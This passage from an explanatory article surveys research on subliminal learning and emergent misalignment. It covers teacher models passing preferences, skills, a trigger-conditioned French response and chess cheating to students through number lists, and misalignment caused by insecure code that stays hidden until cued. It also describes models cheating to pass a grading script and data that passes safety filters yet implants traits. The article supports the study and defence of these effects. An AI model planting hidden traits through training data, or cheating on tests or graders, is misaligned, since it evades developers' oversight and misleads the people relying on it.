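The student named the teacher's animal more often than the original model did. In a similar experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raised the share of answers that mentioned a wolf from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with the model's default system prompt, and up to 97.9% with a different one.

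A student usually picks up traits unrelated to the task only if it and the teacher share a starting model. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls passed between copies of one model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Later experiments transferred a skill and a conditional behaviour as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters accurately and had it answer unrelated everyday instructions. Fine-tuning a student on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the teacher scored 95.2%. Another teacher answered in French only when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on number lists generated by this teacher answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names.

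Dubiński and colleagues also altered a teacher so that it always tried to cheat in a chess game it could not win fairly. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from unaltered or randomly altered teachers tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so number training alone does not explain the result. The students in the chess experiment and in the French experiment with the 23.5% result learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which contain more information than ordinary text, while the letter-counting student needed only the text.

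### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with an argument about gradients. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and L the loss that measures how far a model is from having the trait. The teacher takes a small training step towards the trait, Δ_T = −ε∇L(θ₀). If J is the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on the number prompts, the teacher's step changes those outputs by about JΔ_T. A student that starts at θ₀ and takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs then moves by

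$$\Delta_S=\eta J^\top J\Delta_T,\qquad \nabla L(\theta_0)^\top\Delta_S=-\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\le 0$$

To a first approximation, the student's trait loss therefore falls whatever the prompts are about, unless the teacher's step left the number outputs unchanged.

Suppose a model has two parameters, p and q, both starting at 0. The trait's strength is p, and the number output is p + q. The teacher raises p to 0.1, so its number output becomes 0.1. The student matches this by raising both parameters to 0.05, and acquires half the trait. If the student were instead a different model whose number output was q − p, copying the same 0.1 would raise q and lower p, which would weaken the trait.

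*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this proof covers only the student's first step near the shared starting point and does not guarantee that later steps move in the same direction.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned the digits, while the student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student still recognised 55.3% of real digits on average across 100 runs.

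The student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, about the level of chance, though the student matched the extra outputs just as well. This method requires knowing which trait to remove. A more general mitigation, which keeps the student close to its starting model early in training, reduced accuracy only to 49.0%.

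A system prompt does not change the teacher's parameters, so the gradient argument does not cover teachers that get a trait from a prompt. Blank and colleagues found that the prompt shifts the teacher's internal activations in a consistent direction, called a *steering vector*, and that fine-tuning gives the student a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the trait. In one model, the steering vectors for four of the 16 animals tested could not directly produce a preference for the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. Models that represent concepts in different directions would not share the effect, which explains why transfer between them is rare.

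### How robust is subliminal learning?

Many of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The *rank* limits how complicated the addition can be. Nief and colleagues found that, with the default system prompt, the share of answers mentioning wolves was 9.1% at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. At rank 32, removing the system prompt used in training cut the share from 50.4% to 12.9%.

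Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences in three language models when they trained all the weights. Kitkana and Arora's digit network shows that transfer doesn't require LoRA in principle, but that network is far simpler than a language model. The experiments with letter counting, French and chess all used LoRA, so they don't show whether transfer in language models depends on it.

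This limits what the results imply for commercial models. Still, developers who distil several specialists into a student from the same checkpoint meet the main condition for subliminal learning. On-policy distillation also gives the student the teacher's probabilities, which strengthened transfer in some of these experiments. But it is unclear how much would transfer if developers trained all the weights on large, varied datasets.

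### Emergent misalignment

Visible flaws in training data can also affect a model's behaviour far outside the task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The fine-tuned model went on to praise Nazis, lie about factual questions and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, a pattern called *emergent misalignment*.

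In a control experiment, the requests stated that the insecure code was for teaching. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the broad misalignment largely disappeared, although the code was nearly identical. The insecure code alone therefore could not explain the misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated correct and incorrect answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. Training on the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, while training on the correct ones did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. They also cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time.

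One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Flawed answers are more probable from a character who gives bad advice, so fine-tuning on them strengthens that character, including behaviour that the examples never showed. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature that responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking a small group of such features, represented as directions in the model's activations, throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero.

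The form of the data matters too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on generated instructions and responses based on the same content did, even across models. This may be because the generated responses show the assistant itself behaving like a villain rather than describing one.

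The effect varies in size, and some measurements of it are hard to interpret. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code caused emergent misalignment only in models specialised for programming. *Position* (2026), a critique of this research, trained models on odd but harmless preferences and measured misalignment rates of 5.9% and 4.5%, compared with 4.0% in an earlier experiment with deliberately insecure code. Small rates may reflect a general change in the model's answers instead of anything malicious in the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a benchmark that includes matched harmless training data and separates misalignment from loss of ability.

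### Why checking each example is not enough

A filter on individual examples sees only the dataset D, but the trained policy also depends on the starting parameters:

$$\pi=A(\theta_0,D)$$

The effect of training data depends on the whole training procedure, including which student model is trained. Number lists generated by a teacher that prefers owls can pass that preference to one student and leave another unchanged, so testing the lists alone cannot show which students they will affect. Filtering drives by cost failed to remove a dangerous manoeuvre because it sometimes ended safely. In subliminal learning, a student can pick up harmful behaviour even when none of the examples show it.

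Even the choice of training examples can give a model a trait. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's stated favourite animal without a teacher, by training it on random numbers and leaving selected ones out of the loss. The most effective numbers differed between models and even between training runs, so a fixed list of forbidden numbers would not work. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a related method that selects existing data according to a biased teacher's preferences, so a model that filters training data could pass on a bias through its selections.

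Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Screening the student's own text may not help either. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used on-policy distillation with misaligned teachers and removed misaligned student responses before each update. The filter rejected 15–20% of responses. Final misalignment rates in three model families were 39.6%, 37.6% and 33.8% with the filter, and 39.3%, 36.8% and 34.4% without it. The teacher's token probabilities changed the student even on responses that passed the filter.

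Diluting bad data with good data can hide the misalignment that the bad data causes. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. On standard questions, its misalignment rate stayed below 0.4%. When the prompt asked for answers as a Python string, which resembled the code data, the rate was 22.3%. In another test, 20% of the data consisted of poisonous recipes, all for fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

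Attempts to repair a misaligned model have the same problem. Wang and colleagues found that training on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated emergent misalignment on their tests. But in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, models could still become misaligned when prompts contained coding cues, even after training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations.

*Inoculation prompting* adds a statement to the training prompt that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, such as permission to cheat on a programming task. This prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but similar prompts could still trigger it, including some that asked for the opposite behaviour. Training on the student's own outputs or including reasoning reduced the remaining misalignment but did not eliminate it.

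Adding clean data can make flawed data more harmful. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on programming solutions that cheated, with an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Its misalignment rate was 7%, about the same as before training. Training on a mix of one part of this data and four parts of clean data with an ordinary prompt raised the rate to 16% when the grading-script instruction was present.

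They argue that the clean examples show the model what sets the cheating examples apart. If every example has both the programming task and the instruction, the model tends to associate cheating with the task. Adding clean examples, which have honest solutions and no instruction, makes it associate cheating with the instruction instead. The experiments used small models and specially built datasets, but they show that an example's effect can depend on the other examples in the training data.

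Developers can learn more by testing the student with prompts that resemble each part of its training data, and by comparing it with another student trained on matched clean data. Internal measurements may also help. Wang and colleagues saw a persona feature become more active when only 5% of the data was flawed, while their standard test still showed no misalignment. However, they found that feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned, so it may not detect other kinds of unwanted behaviour.
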